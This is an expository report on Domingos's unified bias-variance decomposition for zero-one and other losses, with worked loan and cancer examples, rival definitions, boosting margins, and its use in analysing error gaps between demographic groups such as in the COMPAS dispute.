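# The unified bias-variance decomposition for classification and its use in explaining error gaps between groups

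## Expected error, its three parts, and error gaps between groups

The bias-variance decomposition is a formula in statistics and machine learning that splits the average error of a prediction method into three parts. Noise is the error that no method could avoid with the information available. Bias is the error of the method's typical prediction, and the word does not mean prejudice in this report. Variance is the error that comes from which data the method happened to learn from. Statisticians first worked out the formula for predictions of numbers. *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Domingos, 2000) gave one set of definitions that covers both these predictions and classification, where a prediction is a category and is either right or wrong. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) applied those definitions to each group of people separately, to study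 why a classifier makes more mistakes about one group than another.

### Learners, losses and training sets

A learner is a procedure that takes examples with known answers and produces a model, which predicts the answers for new cases. Suppose a bank has records of 5,000 past loans, each listing features of the borrower (income, debts, credit history) and whether the borrower repaid. These records are the training set. A method for growing decision trees is a learner, and the tree it produces from these records is a model.

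A loss function measures how wrong a prediction is. Squared loss, the usual choice for numbers, is $(t-y)^2$, where $t$ is the true outcome and $y$ is the prediction, so predicting 3 for a pupil whose grade turns out to be 1 gives a loss of 4. Zero-one loss, the usual choice for classes, is 1 for a wrong class and 0 for a right one, so its average is the error rate.

The bank's 5,000 loans are one of many training sets it might have drawn. With records from other months, the same learner would have produced a somewhat different tree, which would have misclassified different applicants. An evaluation of the learner shouldn't depend on which set the bank happened to draw, so theorists average the loss over all the possible training sets of the same size. They hold the size fixed because the amount of data is one of the things they want to study. The other training sets aren't available, so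 in practice researchers imitate them by resampling the one they have.

### The error no model can avoid

The optimal prediction, written $y_*$, is the prediction with the lowest expected loss given the available features, $x$. For squared loss, it is the mean outcome among people who share those features. Its expected loss is the noise, $N(x)$. For example, if two pupils gave the same answers to every question in a survey, a model given only those answers must predict the same grade average for both. If their actual averages are 2 and 4, the optimal prediction under squared loss is 3. This gives a loss of 1 for each pupil, so the noise is 1.

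The same idea applies to classification. If seven of every ten pupils with a certain record pass an exam, the optimal prediction for that record is "pass". This prediction is wrong three times in ten, so the noise is 0.3. The average noise over a population is the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any model could achieve with those features.

Real cases look much like the two pupils. For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 families from a long-running American study. Hundreds of researchers had tried to predict the grades of children in the study at age 15 from data collected up to age 9. The best algorithm predicted an average of 3.15 for a boy called Charles in the paper, whose actual average was 1.75. That term, Charles had been attending an online school from the family basement, where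 he often played video games. Any other child with the same survey record would have received the same prediction, though most of them presumably were not in Charles's situation.

The Bayes error is the lowest achievable error only for a given set of features. Charles's basement came years after the survey, so no question put to him at nine could have revealed it. Another child, Hennessey, said in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available, but in the interview she described physical fights and being thrown out of the house. Her average was 1.25 against a prediction of 2.71, and a finer scale might have distinguished her from children with milder troubles. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (Yan and Rahal, 2024) argues that what researchers call irreducible error is irreducible only relative to what they have measured, and that nobody can tell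 how much of it better measurement would remove.

### The decomposition for squared loss

Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, brought the formula to the attention of machine-learning researchers. Fix one set of features $x$. Let $y$ be the prediction that the learner makes after training on a randomly drawn training set $D$, and let $y_m$ be the mean of those predictions over all the training sets. Then split the error of a single prediction into three steps:

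$$t-y=(t-y_*)+(y_*-y_m)+(y_m-y).$$

Now square both sides and average over outcomes and training sets. The right-hand side gives three squares and three cross terms, and the cross terms all vanish. The middle step is a constant. The outer steps each average to zero, because $y_*$ is the mean of $t$ and $y_m$ is the mean of $y$. They are also independent of each other, since a new pupil's grade has no bearing on which training set the learner happened to receive. What remains is

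$$E_{D,t}[(t-y)^2]=\underbrace{E_t[(t-y_*)^2]}_{\text{noise}}+\underbrace{(y_*-y_m)^2}_{\text{bias}}+\underbrace{E_D[(y_m-y)^2]}_{\text{variance}}.$$

Some authors call the middle term "bias squared". Geman and colleagues call it "bias", as does Domingos, who treats the square as just a consequence of using squared loss.

In the example of the two pupils, the three parts add up to the expected error. Suppose there are four equally likely training sets, and the learner trained on each predicts 1, 2, 2 and 3 respectively for pupils with this record. The mean prediction is 2 and the optimal one is 3, so the bias is 1. The squared distances from the mean prediction are 1, 0, 0 and 1, so the variance is 0.5. Adding the noise of 1 gives 2.5. Calculating the expected error directly gives the same result, because the average loss is 0.5 on the pupil with a 2 and 4.5 on the pupil with a 4, and the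 mean of those is 2.5.

Geman and colleagues use nearest-neighbour prediction to show what raises or lowers the terms. This method averages the outcomes of the $k$ training examples most similar to the new case. With $k=1$, the prediction copies the outcome of the most similar example. Its bias is small when data are plentiful, but the prediction varies a lot between training sets. With $k$ equal to the size of the training set, every case gets the overall average, which hardly changes between training sets but ignores everything particular about the case.

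From examples like this they famously concluded that "the price to pay for achieving low bias is high variance." The formula doesn't imply this, since all the terms in a sum can shrink together. Neal (2019), in *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, measured bias and variance in neural networks and found that both can fall as the networks get wider. Neal also pointed out that variance falls over much of the range in the 1992 paper's own neural-network experiments. Making an overly simple model more flexible therefore need not increase its variance. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) still shows the textbook U-shaped error curve, though it labels the figure schematic and adds that a larger dataset may lower the variance curve and shift the useful range of complexity.

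*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) applies the same split to large AI models. It sets noise to zero and computes the share of a model's error due to variance. A share of 0 means the model's errors are perfectly consistent, and a share of 1 means they are all inconsistent.

### Why the formula does not carry over to classes

The derivation depends on $y_m$, a mean of predictions, but classes have no mean. For example, if a learner predicts "repay" after training on four datasets and "default" after training on six, no class is the average of those ten predictions.

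One way around this is to code the classes as 1 and 0 and predict a probability. As Geman and colleagues note, the optimal prediction under squared loss is then the probability of the class given the features, and the decomposition holds for the probability estimates. But the error rate depends only on whether each estimate is above or below 0.5. If the true probability of repayment is 0.9, improving the estimate from 0.6 to 0.9 greatly reduces the squared error but doesn't change any decisions.

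Another obstacle is that variance can lower the error rate in classification. Suppose everyone with certain features repays, and the learner predicts "default" after training on six datasets out of ten. Its error rate on these people is 0.6. If it had no variance and always made its most frequent prediction, its error rate would rise to 1. This can't happen under squared loss, where variance can only add to the total error.

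Heskes (2025) proved in *Bias-variance decompositions* that zero-one loss cannot have a clean decomposition. A decomposition is clean if noise, bias and variance add up to the expected loss, noise does not depend on the learner's predictions, and variance does not depend on the true outcomes. Among continuous losses that are zero only for a perfect prediction, squared distance is the only symmetric one with a clean decomposition, up to a change of variables. Domingos's earlier approach keeps the same definitions of noise, bias and variance for every loss but changes the rule for combining them.

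### Error gaps between groups

The error gap between two groups is the difference between their expected losses. If a classifier is wrong about 12% of men and 7% of women, the gap is five percentage points. Chen and colleagues call this gap the discrimination level, but warn that in some domains it may not count as discriminatory.

A model can make two kinds of mistake when predicting a yes-or-no outcome. A group's false positive rate is the share of its members with negative outcomes for whom the model predicted a positive one. If the outcome is reoffending, for example, this is the share of non-reoffending defendants whom the model predicted would reoffend. The false negative rate is the share of members with positive outcomes for whom the model predicted a negative one. A group's base rate is the share of all its members whose outcome is positive.

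Base rates can drive all of these numbers in ways that have little to do with the model's quality. In a census dataset that Chen and colleagues analyse, 30% of the men and 10% of the women earned more than $50,000. A useless model that predicts "under $50,000" for everyone is therefore wrong about 30% of the men and 10% of the women. The error rates differ by 20 percentage points, but both groups have a false positive rate of 0% and a false negative rate of 100%.

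The reverse also happens. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* (2024) gives an example in which professional thieves reoffend 90% of the time and amateurs 10% of the time. One group has 100 professionals and 10 amateurs, and the other has 10 professionals and 100 amateurs. The best possible rule predicts that professionals will reoffend and amateurs won't.

| | Mostly professionals | Mostly amateurs |
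|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 83% | 17% |
| False positive rate | 53% | 1% |
| False negative rate | 1% | 53% |
| Error rate | 10% | 10% |

The gaps in the false positive and false negative rates are very large even though the rule has no bias or variance, the noise is 10% for everyone, and the overall error gap is zero.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, turned this into a formula. Write $p$ for the base rate and PPV for the share of people flagged as high-risk who do go on to reoffend. Then

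$$\text{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR}).$$

If a score has the same PPV in two groups with different base rates, its false positive and false negative rates cannot both match. Chouldechova was responding to a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score of a defendant's risk of reoffending. ProPublica had reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to receive a high-risk label. In the Florida data behind that report, the recidivism rate was 51% among black defendants and 39% among white defendants, so at least one of the two error rates had to differ between the groups at any cutoff where PPV was equal.

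Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, point out that when the distribution of true risk differs between groups, the groups' error rates will differ even if the algorithm captures each person's risk accurately. A gap alone is thus weak evidence of a defect in the model.

### Three explanations and their remedies

The decomposition suggests three possible sources of an error gap between groups. One is a difference in bias, since the model may be too simple for one of the groups. For example, if the chance of repayment rises with income and then levels off, a straight line can fit a group whose incomes lie on the slope but badly misjudge a group whose incomes span the bend. More records of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong line, so the remedy is a more flexible model.

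A model can also be too simple because it has to treat the groups alike. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that women are typically less likely than men with similar criminal histories to commit a future violent crime, so a gender-neutral score can overstate women's risk, and Wisconsin has moved to gender-specific tools. In Chen and colleagues' version of the decomposition, the optimal prediction may depend on group membership, so a model without access to that information can be biased.

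People tend to attribute error gaps between groups to too little data, which corresponds to a difference in variance. When the training set includes only a few dozen members of a group, predictions for that group depend heavily on which members were included. Chen and colleagues add that a very flexible model can also have high variance on a group whose features are more widely spread. The remedy is to collect more training examples from the groups that have too few.

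The features may also predict less well for one group, which is a difference in noise. In that case, neither a better model nor more training cases will close the gap without making predictions worse for somebody, so the remaining option is to measure new features. Lundberg and colleagues point out that adding cases reduces learning error but not noise, while adding features reduces noise but may increase learning error, because the number of possible feature combinations grows exponentially. For a small group, then, adding features without adding people may just replace noise with variance. Lundberg and colleagues' own task had 12,942 features and 2,121 training cases, and the best entry scored 0.19 on a scale where 0 means guessing the average for everyone and 1 means perfect prediction. Newer work with administrative records has begun to reach high accuracy on some life outcomes, according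 to Yan and Rahal.

### Statistical bias and prejudice

Statistical bias can arise without ill will, as when a straight line is fitted to a curve. Prejudice concerns how people treat one another. For instance, the economist Gary Becker's notion of taste-based discrimination covers an employer who gives up profit by refusing to hire exceptionally qualified minority applicants. Chouldechova similarly calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one."

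The confusion does most damage in the other direction, when a model with no statistical bias reproduces prejudice in its data. In the United States, police often arrest black and white people at different rates for the same offence, particularly for low-level crimes such as minor drug use. Corbett-Davies and Goel use the term label bias for cases like this, where the recorded outcome is a distorted measure of the one that matters. A model could predict arrests as well as the features allow, with zero bias and zero variance, and still overstate how often members of the more heavily policed group break the law. The decomposition cannot detect this, because noise, bias and variance are all measured against the recorded outcome, and Chen and colleagues explicitly exclude such errors. Practitioners often deal with label bias by predicting an outcome they trust more, such as arrests for violent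 offences.

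## Domingos's definitions and the proof for classification error

The squared-loss formula measures everything against a mean prediction, and classes have no mean. Domingos gets around this by asking what the mean does in that formula. The mean of a set of predictions is the number with the smallest average squared distance from them, and "smallest average loss" makes sense for classes as well as for numbers. So for any loss $L$, the main prediction $y_m$ is the value $y'$ that minimises

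$$E_D[L(y,y')],$$

where $y$ is the learner's prediction and the average runs over training sets. Under squared loss this gives the mean again. Under absolute loss, $|t-y|$, it gives the median, and under zero-one loss it gives the most frequent class. The main prediction needn't be one that the learner ever makes. If half the training sets lead to a prediction of 1 and half to a prediction of 2, the main prediction under squared loss is 1.5.

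Noise, bias and variance then have one definition each, whatever the loss:

$$N(x)=E_t[L(t,y_*)],\qquad B(x)=L(y_*,y_m),\qquad V(x)=E_D[L(y_m,y)].$$

Under zero-one loss, noise is the probability that the outcome differs from the optimal prediction. Bias on an example is 0 if the learner's most frequent prediction is the optimal one and 1 if it isn't. Variance is the share of training sets on which the learner's prediction differs from its most frequent one. It doesn't involve the true outcome, so a researcher could measure it on applicants whose loans haven't yet come due.

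The three quantities combine as

$$E_{D,t}[L(t,y)]=c_1N(x)+B(x)+c_2V(x).$$

For squared loss both coefficients are 1, which gives back the standard formula. For zero-one loss with two classes,

$$c_1=2P_D(y=y_*)-1,\qquad c_2=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{if } y_m=y_*\\ -1 & \text{if } y_m\neq y_*.\end{cases}$$

Here $P_D(y=y_*)$ is the share of training sets on which the learner makes the optimal prediction.

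### The proof for two classes

Fix one set of features $x$, and begin with a single trained model that predicts $y$. If $y$ is the optimal prediction, its expected loss is $N(x)$ by definition. If $y$ is the other class, then it is right exactly when the optimal prediction is wrong. That happens with probability $N(x)$, so its expected loss is $1-N(x)$. One line covers both cases:

$$E_t[L(t,y)]=L(y_*,y)+c_0N(x),$$

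with $c_0=+1$ if $y=y_*$ and $c_0=-1$ otherwise.

Now average over training sets. The noise is the same for all of them, so only $c_0$ and $L(y_*,y)$ need averaging. The average of $c_0$ is $P_D(y=y_*)-P_D(y\neq y_*)$, which equals $2P_D(y=y_*)-1$ and is therefore $c_1$. The average of $L(y_*,y)$ is the share of training sets on which the learner misses the optimal prediction. This gives

$$E_{D,t}[L(t,y)]=c_1N(x)+P_D(y\neq y_*).$$

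It remains to split $P_D(y\neq y_*)$ into bias and variance. If the main prediction is optimal, the bias is 0, and the learner misses the optimal prediction exactly when it departs from its main prediction, so $P_D(y\neq y_*)=V(x)$. If the main prediction is not optimal, the bias is 1. Because there are only two classes, the learner then makes the optimal prediction exactly when it departs from its main prediction, so $P_D(y=y_*)=V(x)$ and $P_D(y\neq y_*)=1-V(x)$. In both cases $P_D(y\neq y_*)=B(x)+c_2V(x)$, and substituting this into the previous line completes the proof.

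(Readers who go to the original should know about a misprint just before this theorem. Domingos writes that variance "increases error on biased examples but decreases it on biased ones", where the first "biased" should be "unbiased".)

### One example, checked directly

Suppose 80% of applicants with a certain record repay, so the optimal prediction is "repay" and the noise is 0.2. For these applicants, 70% of training sets lead one learner to predict "repay", while only 30% lead a second learner to do so.

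| | "Repay" on 70% of training sets | "Repay" on 30% of training sets |
|---|---|---|
| Main prediction | repay | default |
| Bias | 0 | 1 |
| Variance | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| $c_1$ | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| $c_1N$ | 0.08 | −0.08 |
| $c_2V$ | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Expected loss | 0.38 | 0.62 |

The direct calculation multiplies how often the learner makes each prediction by how often that prediction is wrong, then adds the results. "Repay" is wrong 20% of the time and "default" 80% of the time, so the 70% learner has an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38. The 30% learner has an expected loss of 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.62.

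*Bias-Variance Analysis of Support Vector Machines* (Valentini and Dietterich, 2004) offers another check, by counting cases. Noise means that the outcome differs from the optimal prediction, bias that the optimal prediction differs from the main one, and variance that the main prediction differs from the one the model actually made. With two classes, each mismatch switches the answer to the other class and a second switches it back, so a prediction is wrong when the number of mismatches is odd. On an unbiased example, this happens when exactly one of noise and variance occurs, which has probability $N+V-2NV$, or 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.12 = 0.38. On a biased example, it happens when both or neither occur, which has probability 0.62.

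The term $2NV$ is easy to overlook. Valentini and Dietterich note that it stays below 0.02 when noise and variance are both below 0.1, but here it is 0.12. As a result, removing the variance changes the error by less than the table suggests. A learner that always predicted "repay" would have an error of 0.2, so variance costs the 70% learner 0.18, even though its variance is 0.3. The other 0.12 disappears into $c_1$, which would rise from 0.4 to 1 if the variance were gone. The algebra is clearer in the form

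$$E_{D,t}[L(t,y)]=N(x)+\bigl(1-2N(x)\bigr)P_D(y\neq y_*),$$

which follows from writing out $c_1$ in the line before the bias-variance split. The noisier the example, the less any improvement in the learner can achieve.

Bias under zero-one loss is also always either 0 or 1. A learner that predicts "repay" on 51% of training sets has a bias of 0 and a variance of 0.49. At 49%, it has a bias of 1 and the same variance. The expected loss rises only from 0.494 to 0.506, but its attribution changes completely. When a learner's predictions are almost evenly split across training sets, the label "biased" or "unbiased" doesn't mean much on its own.

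### When variance and noise lower the error

The minus sign applies when the main prediction is wrong. With two classes, any prediction that differs from a wrong main prediction is correct, so variance lowers the error rate. Kong and Dietterich's 1995 decomposition had already accounted for this by allowing variance itself to be negative. Domingos keeps variance nonnegative and puts the minus sign in its coefficient.

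Leo Breiman's bagging method trains the same learner on many resampled copies of the training set and takes the majority vote of the models. Breiman called a learner order-correct on an example if it predicts the optimal class more often than any other, and showed that bagging makes such a learner nearly optimal. Domingos points out that order-correct means unbiased. Voting removes the variance and leaves the main prediction, so it helps only if the main prediction is right.

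*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines the same problem in language models that continue training on questions without answer keys. For each question, the model produces a batch of answers, and the training procedure treats the most common one as correct. With two possible answers, Wang and colleagues prove that the chance of a wrong label is $B+(1-2B)V$, which is Domingos's two-class formula without noise. $B$ is 1 if the answer the model is most likely to give is wrong, and 0 otherwise. $V$ is the chance that a batch has a different majority answer. The randomness comes from sampling answers rather than drawing training sets.

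They also show that $V$ shrinks exponentially with the size of the batch. If the model gets a question right 60% of the time, the label is wrong 40% of the time with a single answer, about 25% with a majority of 11, and about 2% with a majority of 101. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the same batch sizes give wrong labels about 60%, 75% and 98% of the time. Without outside information, nobody can generally tell which kind of question they have, because a decisive wrong majority looks just as reliable as a decisive right one.

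Noise can also lower the error when $c_1$ is negative, which happens when the learner misses the optimal prediction on more than half of the training sets. Suppose the repayment rate in the example fell from 80% to 60%, raising the noise from 0.2 to 0.4, and the predictions stayed the same. The 70% learner's error would rise from 0.38 to 0.46, but the 30% learner's would fall from 0.62 to 0.54, because more of the people it predicts will default would do so.

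Domingos concludes that a high noise level can "in principle be beneficial to performance", but only a learner that does worse than a coin toss on the example benefits, and its error there never drops below 0.5, however much noise there is. The calculation also holds the predictions fixed. In practice, noisier outcomes would also appear in the training sets and change the learner's predictions.

### Net variance

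Averaging the two-class formula over all examples gives

$$E_{D,t,x}[L(t,y)]=E_x[c_1N(x)]+E_x[B(x)]+E_x[(1-2B(x))V(x)].$$

Domingos calls the last term the net variance. The factor $1-2B(x)$ is +1 on unbiased examples and −1 on biased ones, so net variance is the error that variance adds on unbiased examples minus the error it removes on biased ones.

For example, suppose there is no noise and a learner is unbiased on 80% of applicants, where its variance is 0.1, and biased on the other 20%, where its variance is 0.3. The average bias is 0.2 and the average variance is 0.14, but the net variance is only 0.08 − 0.06 = 0.02. The error rate is therefore 0.22. If the variance on the biased applicants rose to 0.5, the net variance would be −0.02 and the error rate would fall to 0.18, below the average bias.

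Domingos thinks this helps explain why unstable learners such as decision trees can classify so well even when data are scarce. Much of the variance that would add to their error under squared loss cancels out. This cancellation also makes average variance alone a poor guide to error. *The Hot Mess of AI* mainly measures the share of a model's error due to variance, but it doesn't compute that share for zero-one loss, because the average bias and the average variance add up to the error only if each example's variance carries its own sign.

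Noise is hard to measure in practice. The program that Domingos published with the paper, *Bias-Variance Decomposition for Zero-One Loss* (2000), treats the noise as zero, so it takes each recorded outcome as the optimal prediction. In the loan example, it would count the 70% learner as unbiased on the 80% of applicants who repaid and biased on the 20% who defaulted. It would report an average bias of 0.2 and a net variance of 0.24 − 0.06 = 0.18. The total of 0.38 is correct, but the 0.2 is noise, since the learner has no bias on these applicants. This error matters little when a researcher compares two settings of a learner on the same data, because the noise is the same for both, but it matters a lot when comparing two groups of people whose outcomes differ in how predictable they are.

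### More than two classes

The two-class proof relies on the fact that whatever isn't one class must be the other. With three or more classes, a learner can depart from a wrong main prediction and land on another wrong class. Domingos shows that the formula still holds, with coefficients that allow for this:

$$c_1=P_D(y=y_*)-P_D(y\neq y_*)\,P(y=t\mid y\neq y_*,\,t\neq y_*),$$

$$c_2=-P_D(y=y_*\mid y\neq y_m)\quad\text{on biased examples,}$$

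and $c_2=1$ on unbiased examples, as before.

Suppose that borrowers with a certain record repay on time with probability 0.6, repay late with probability 0.3 and default with probability 0.1. A learner predicts "on time" on 20% of training sets, "late" on 50% and "default" on 30%. The optimal prediction is "on time", so the noise is 0.4. The main prediction is "late", so the bias is 1 and the variance is 0.5. When the learner predicts something other than "late", it predicts "on time" with probability 0.4, so $c_2=-0.4$. When the prediction and the outcome both differ from "on time", they match with probability 0.5625, so $c_1=0.2-0.8\times0.5625=-0.25$. The expected loss is therefore −0.25 × 0.4 + 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.7. A direct calculation gives the same loss, since the learner is right with probability 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.3.

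A variance of 0.5 therefore reduces the loss by only 0.2 here, whereas with two classes and no other change it would reduce it by the full 0.5. If the predictions that differ from a wrong main prediction are spread evenly over the other classes, $c_2$ is −1 with two classes, −1/3 with four and −1/9 with ten. On unbiased examples, variance adds its full amount to the loss however many classes there are. Domingos infers that the tolerance for variance falls as the number of classes grows, other things being equal, and that the best setting of a learner may change as a result. In nearest-neighbour prediction, for instance, a problem with few classes may call for fewer neighbours.

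*The Hot Mess of AI* gives the coefficient on variance as +1 or −1 for any number of classes, but this is correct only for two. On a four-option question that the model usually gets wrong, the coefficient can be anything from −1 to 0. The mistake doesn't affect the paper's main results, which use a different loss.

### Unequal costs

Many mistakes are worse in one direction. Telling a cancer patient that they are healthy is usually more costly than sending a healthy person for further tests. Domingos extends the two-class formula to any such costs, provided that correct predictions cost nothing. Write $z$ for the class that isn't optimal, and let

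$$r=\frac{L(y_*,z)}{L(z,y_*)}$$

be the cost of predicting $z$ when the truth is $y_*$, divided by the cost of the opposite mistake. Then $c_1=P_D(y=y_*)-r\,P_D(y\neq y_*)$, and $c_2$ is 1 on unbiased examples and $-r$ on biased ones. Equal costs make $r=1$, which restores the zero-one formula.

Suppose a missed cancer has a loss of 10 and a false alarm has a loss of 1. If a patient certainly has cancer and the learner predicts "healthy" after training on 95% of training sets, the bias is 10, the variance is 0.05 (a 5% chance of deviating from the main prediction, with a loss of 1) and $r$ is 10, so the expected loss is 10 − 10 × 0.05 = 9.5. If a patient is certainly healthy and the learner predicts "cancer" after training on 95% of training sets, the bias is 1, the variance is 0.5 and $r$ is 0.1, so the expected loss is 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. The variance is ten times larger for the healthy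 patient, but it reduces the expected loss by only a tenth as much.

Costs also change which prediction counts as the main one. Suppose the learner predicts "healthy" on 60% of training sets and "cancer" on 40%. Measured against those predictions, "healthy" has an average loss of 0.4 × 10 = 4, and "cancer" has an average loss of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The main prediction is therefore "cancer", even though the learner makes it less often. If the patient does have cancer, the learner counts as unbiased, and its entire expected loss of 6 is variance. Changing the costs can therefore turn bias into variance without retraining the learner.

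Domingos left open whether the formula extends to unequal costs with more than two classes. If correct predictions also have a cost, the formula needs an extra term.

### Margins and boosting

Boosting trains a learner repeatedly, each time giving more weight to the examples that earlier models got wrong, and combines the models in a weighted vote. In the 1990s researchers noticed that the vote often kept improving on new cases as they added models, even after it classified every training example correctly. Schapire, Freund and colleagues (1998) proposed an explanation in *Boosting the Margin*. They defined an example's margin as the votes for the correct class minus the most votes for any incorrect one, and related the error on new cases to the margins on the training examples. Correctly classified examples can have small or large margins, and *Boosting the Margin* shows that boosting is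 especially effective at increasing them.

With two classes and votes that sum to 1, the margin is $M(x)=P_D(y=t)-P_D(y\neq t)$, where $D$ is now the collection of weighted training sets behind the vote. Suppose that the outcome is the optimal prediction. If the vote is unbiased, a share $1-V$ of it is correct, so the margin is $1-2V$. If it is biased, only a share $V$ is correct, so the margin is $2V-1$. Domingos combines the two:

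$$M(x)=\pm\,[2B(x)-1]\,[2V(x)-1],$$

with a plus sign when the outcome is the optimal prediction and a minus sign when it isn't. A vote that is 70% correct has a margin of 0.4, with no bias and a variance of 0.3. One that is 30% correct has a margin of −0.4, with a bias of 1 and the same variance. These margins are also the two values of $c_1$ in the loan example. Going the other way, the variance is $\tfrac12(1-|M|)$. (Domingos prints a plus-or-minus sign in this expression, but a two-class variance can't exceed 0.5, so only the minus is possible.)

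Breiman had argued that boosting works by reducing variance, while Schapire and colleagues favoured an explanation based on margins. Domingos considers the two explanations "two faces of the same coin". When the recorded outcome is the optimal prediction, widening the margins means making fewer examples biased, reducing variance on the unbiased ones and increasing it on the biased ones. Someone who looks only at average variance could easily miss this. The results of Schapire and colleagues can also be restated in terms of the bias and variance of the vote on training examples.

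The identity is exact, but it settles less of the dispute than the phrase suggests, because it uses a wider definition of variance. Variance usually measures how much predictions change between random training sets. In the identity, it measures how much the models in one vote disagree, and boosting chooses their training sets deliberately, one after another. Domingos openly says he widened the definition to allow this. A vote can have little variance in this sense and still change a great deal if the original data change.

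*Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers over Finite Hypothesis Sets* (2025) proved the first asymptotically tight margin bound for voting classifiers. *Tight Generalization Bound for AdaBoost* (2026) used a new margin bound to derive an upper bound on the error of AdaBoost, the best-known boosting algorithm. This upper bound matches the known lower bound up to constant factors.

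### Bounds for other losses, and where the formula fails

A loss is a metric if it behaves like a distance. It is zero between identical values, it is the same in both directions, and a detour through a third value never makes it shorter. Zero-one loss and absolute loss are metrics. Squared loss isn't, because going from 0 to 2 costs 4 directly but only 1 + 1 = 2 with a stop at 1. For any metric, Domingos proves that

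$$E_{D,t}[L(t,y)]\le N(x)+B(x)+V(x)$$

and that the expected loss is at least as large as each of $N-B-V$, $B-N-V$ and $V-N-B$. Both parts come from the rule about detours. The path from the outcome to the optimal prediction, on to the main prediction and then to the model's own prediction can't be shorter than the direct path, and averaging over outcomes and training sets gives the upper bound. For the bound $B-N-V$, start at the optimal prediction and travel to the main one by way of the outcome and the model's prediction. The other two work the same way. The lower bounds tell us nothing when noise, bias and variance are of similar size, since all three are then negative.

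For absolute loss, no tighter bounds can be derived from the three quantities alone. Suppose a payment is certain to arrive on its due date, and each of three learners has three equally likely training sets, which lead it to predict the following delays in days.

| Predictions | Noise | Bias | Variance | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 2 | 0 | 2 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 2 | 2/3 | 2 |
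| 2, 2, 4 | 0 | 2 | 2/3 | 8/3 |

All three learners have a median prediction of 2 and the same noise, bias and variance, but their expected losses differ. The smallest loss equals the lower bound and the largest equals the upper bound. For the formula to hold, $c_2$ would have to be −1, 0 and 1 for the three learners respectively.

For any loss, one can choose coefficients after the fact that make the terms add up to the expected loss, so the formula is informative only if a rule gives the coefficients without using the expected loss. With two classes, the rule needs only the noise, bias and variance. With more classes, it also depends on how often the learner's predictions are optimal when they differ from the main prediction, and how often its non-optimal predictions are correct, both of which are probabilities with a plain meaning. For absolute loss, the effect of variance depends on which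 way and how far the predictions stray, and Domingos accepts that the formula does not apply. Heskes's proof rules out a clean decomposition for absolute loss too, whatever the choice of main prediction.

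## Competing definitions and what no decomposition can do

Domingos's formula is one of at least seven ways of relating the error rate to noise, bias and variance that statisticians and computer scientists proposed between 1995 and 2003. In the loan example, where 80% of applicants repay and the learner predicts "repay" on 70% of training sets, it splits the expected loss of 0.38 into 0.08 from noise, 0 from bias and 0.30 from variance. The noise term of 0.08 is awkward because even the best possible model is wrong about 20% of these applicants. Other definitions avoid this problem, but each lacks some other desirable property.

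### Definitions built to add up

Eun Bae Kong and Thomas Dietterich made the earliest proposal in 1995. Their paper *Machine Learning Bias, Statistical Bias, and Statistical Variance of Decision Tree Algorithms* sets the bias on an example to 1 if the learner gets it wrong more than half the time, and to 0 otherwise. Variance is the error rate minus the bias. So the 70% learner has a bias of 0 and a variance of 0.38. The 30% learner, whose error rate is 0.62, has a bias of 1 and a variance of −0.38.

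Their definitions assume that the class of each case is certain, so they include no noise term. With noisy outcomes and more than two classes, even an optimal classifier can count as biased. Suppose borrowers with a given record repay on time with probability 0.4, repay late with probability 0.3 and default with probability 0.3. "On time" is the optimal prediction, but it is wrong 60% of the time. A learner that always predicts "on time" would have a bias of 1 and a variance of −0.4, although its predictions never vary.

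Kohavi and Wolpert (1996), in *Bias Plus Variance Decomposition for Zero-One Loss Functions*, objected to negative variance and offered a decomposition without it. Let $p$ be the probability that an applicant repays and $q$ the share of training sets on which the learner predicts "repay". With two classes, their decomposition is

$$\text{error rate}=\underbrace{p(1-p)}_{\text{noise}}+\underbrace{(p-q)^2}_{\text{bias}}+\underbrace{q(1-q)}_{\text{variance}}.$$

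This is the squared-loss formula with "repay" coded as 1 and "default" as 0. With this coding, squared loss equals zero-one loss, because both are 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. For the 70% learner, the terms are 0.16, 0.01 and 0.21.

The drawback is that the main prediction is now 0.7, which isn't a class. A learner that always predicts "repay" is optimal, with an error rate of 0.20, but its bias is 0.04. A learner that predicts "repay" on 80% of training sets has no bias, but its error rate is 0.32. Removing the first learner's bias would therefore make it worse. Domingos considers this a serious problem, and I think it rules out using the definition to decide how to repair a classifier.

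The noise term of 0.16 also differs from the Bayes error, which is 0.20 here. OpenML's *kohavi wolpert sigma squared*, a reference entry on a platform for sharing machine-learning results, describes the term as the expected cost of the Bayes-optimal classifier, which is the Bayes error. The entry is right, though, that the term is a lower bound on any learner's error.

Using few training sets also inflates the estimated bias. With only ten, the observed share of "repay" predictions will usually differ from the true 0.7, so the estimate averages 0.031 instead of the true 0.01. Kohavi and Wolpert show how to correct for this, but Domingos notes that the corrected estimate can be negative.

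Leo Breiman's 1996 definitions do use the Bayes error as the noise. All the error above it counts as variance if the main prediction is optimal, and as bias if it isn't. The 70% learner has noise 0.20, bias 0 and variance 0.18. The 30% learner has noise 0.20, bias 0.42 and variance 0, even though its prediction differs from the main prediction on 30% of training sets.

### Separating variance from its effect

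James (2003), in *Variance and Bias for General Loss Functions*, traced these disagreements to a coincidence under squared loss, where one number measures both how much the predictions vary and how much error the variation causes. Under other losses these quantities differ, and each definition can capture only one of them. James therefore measured them separately.
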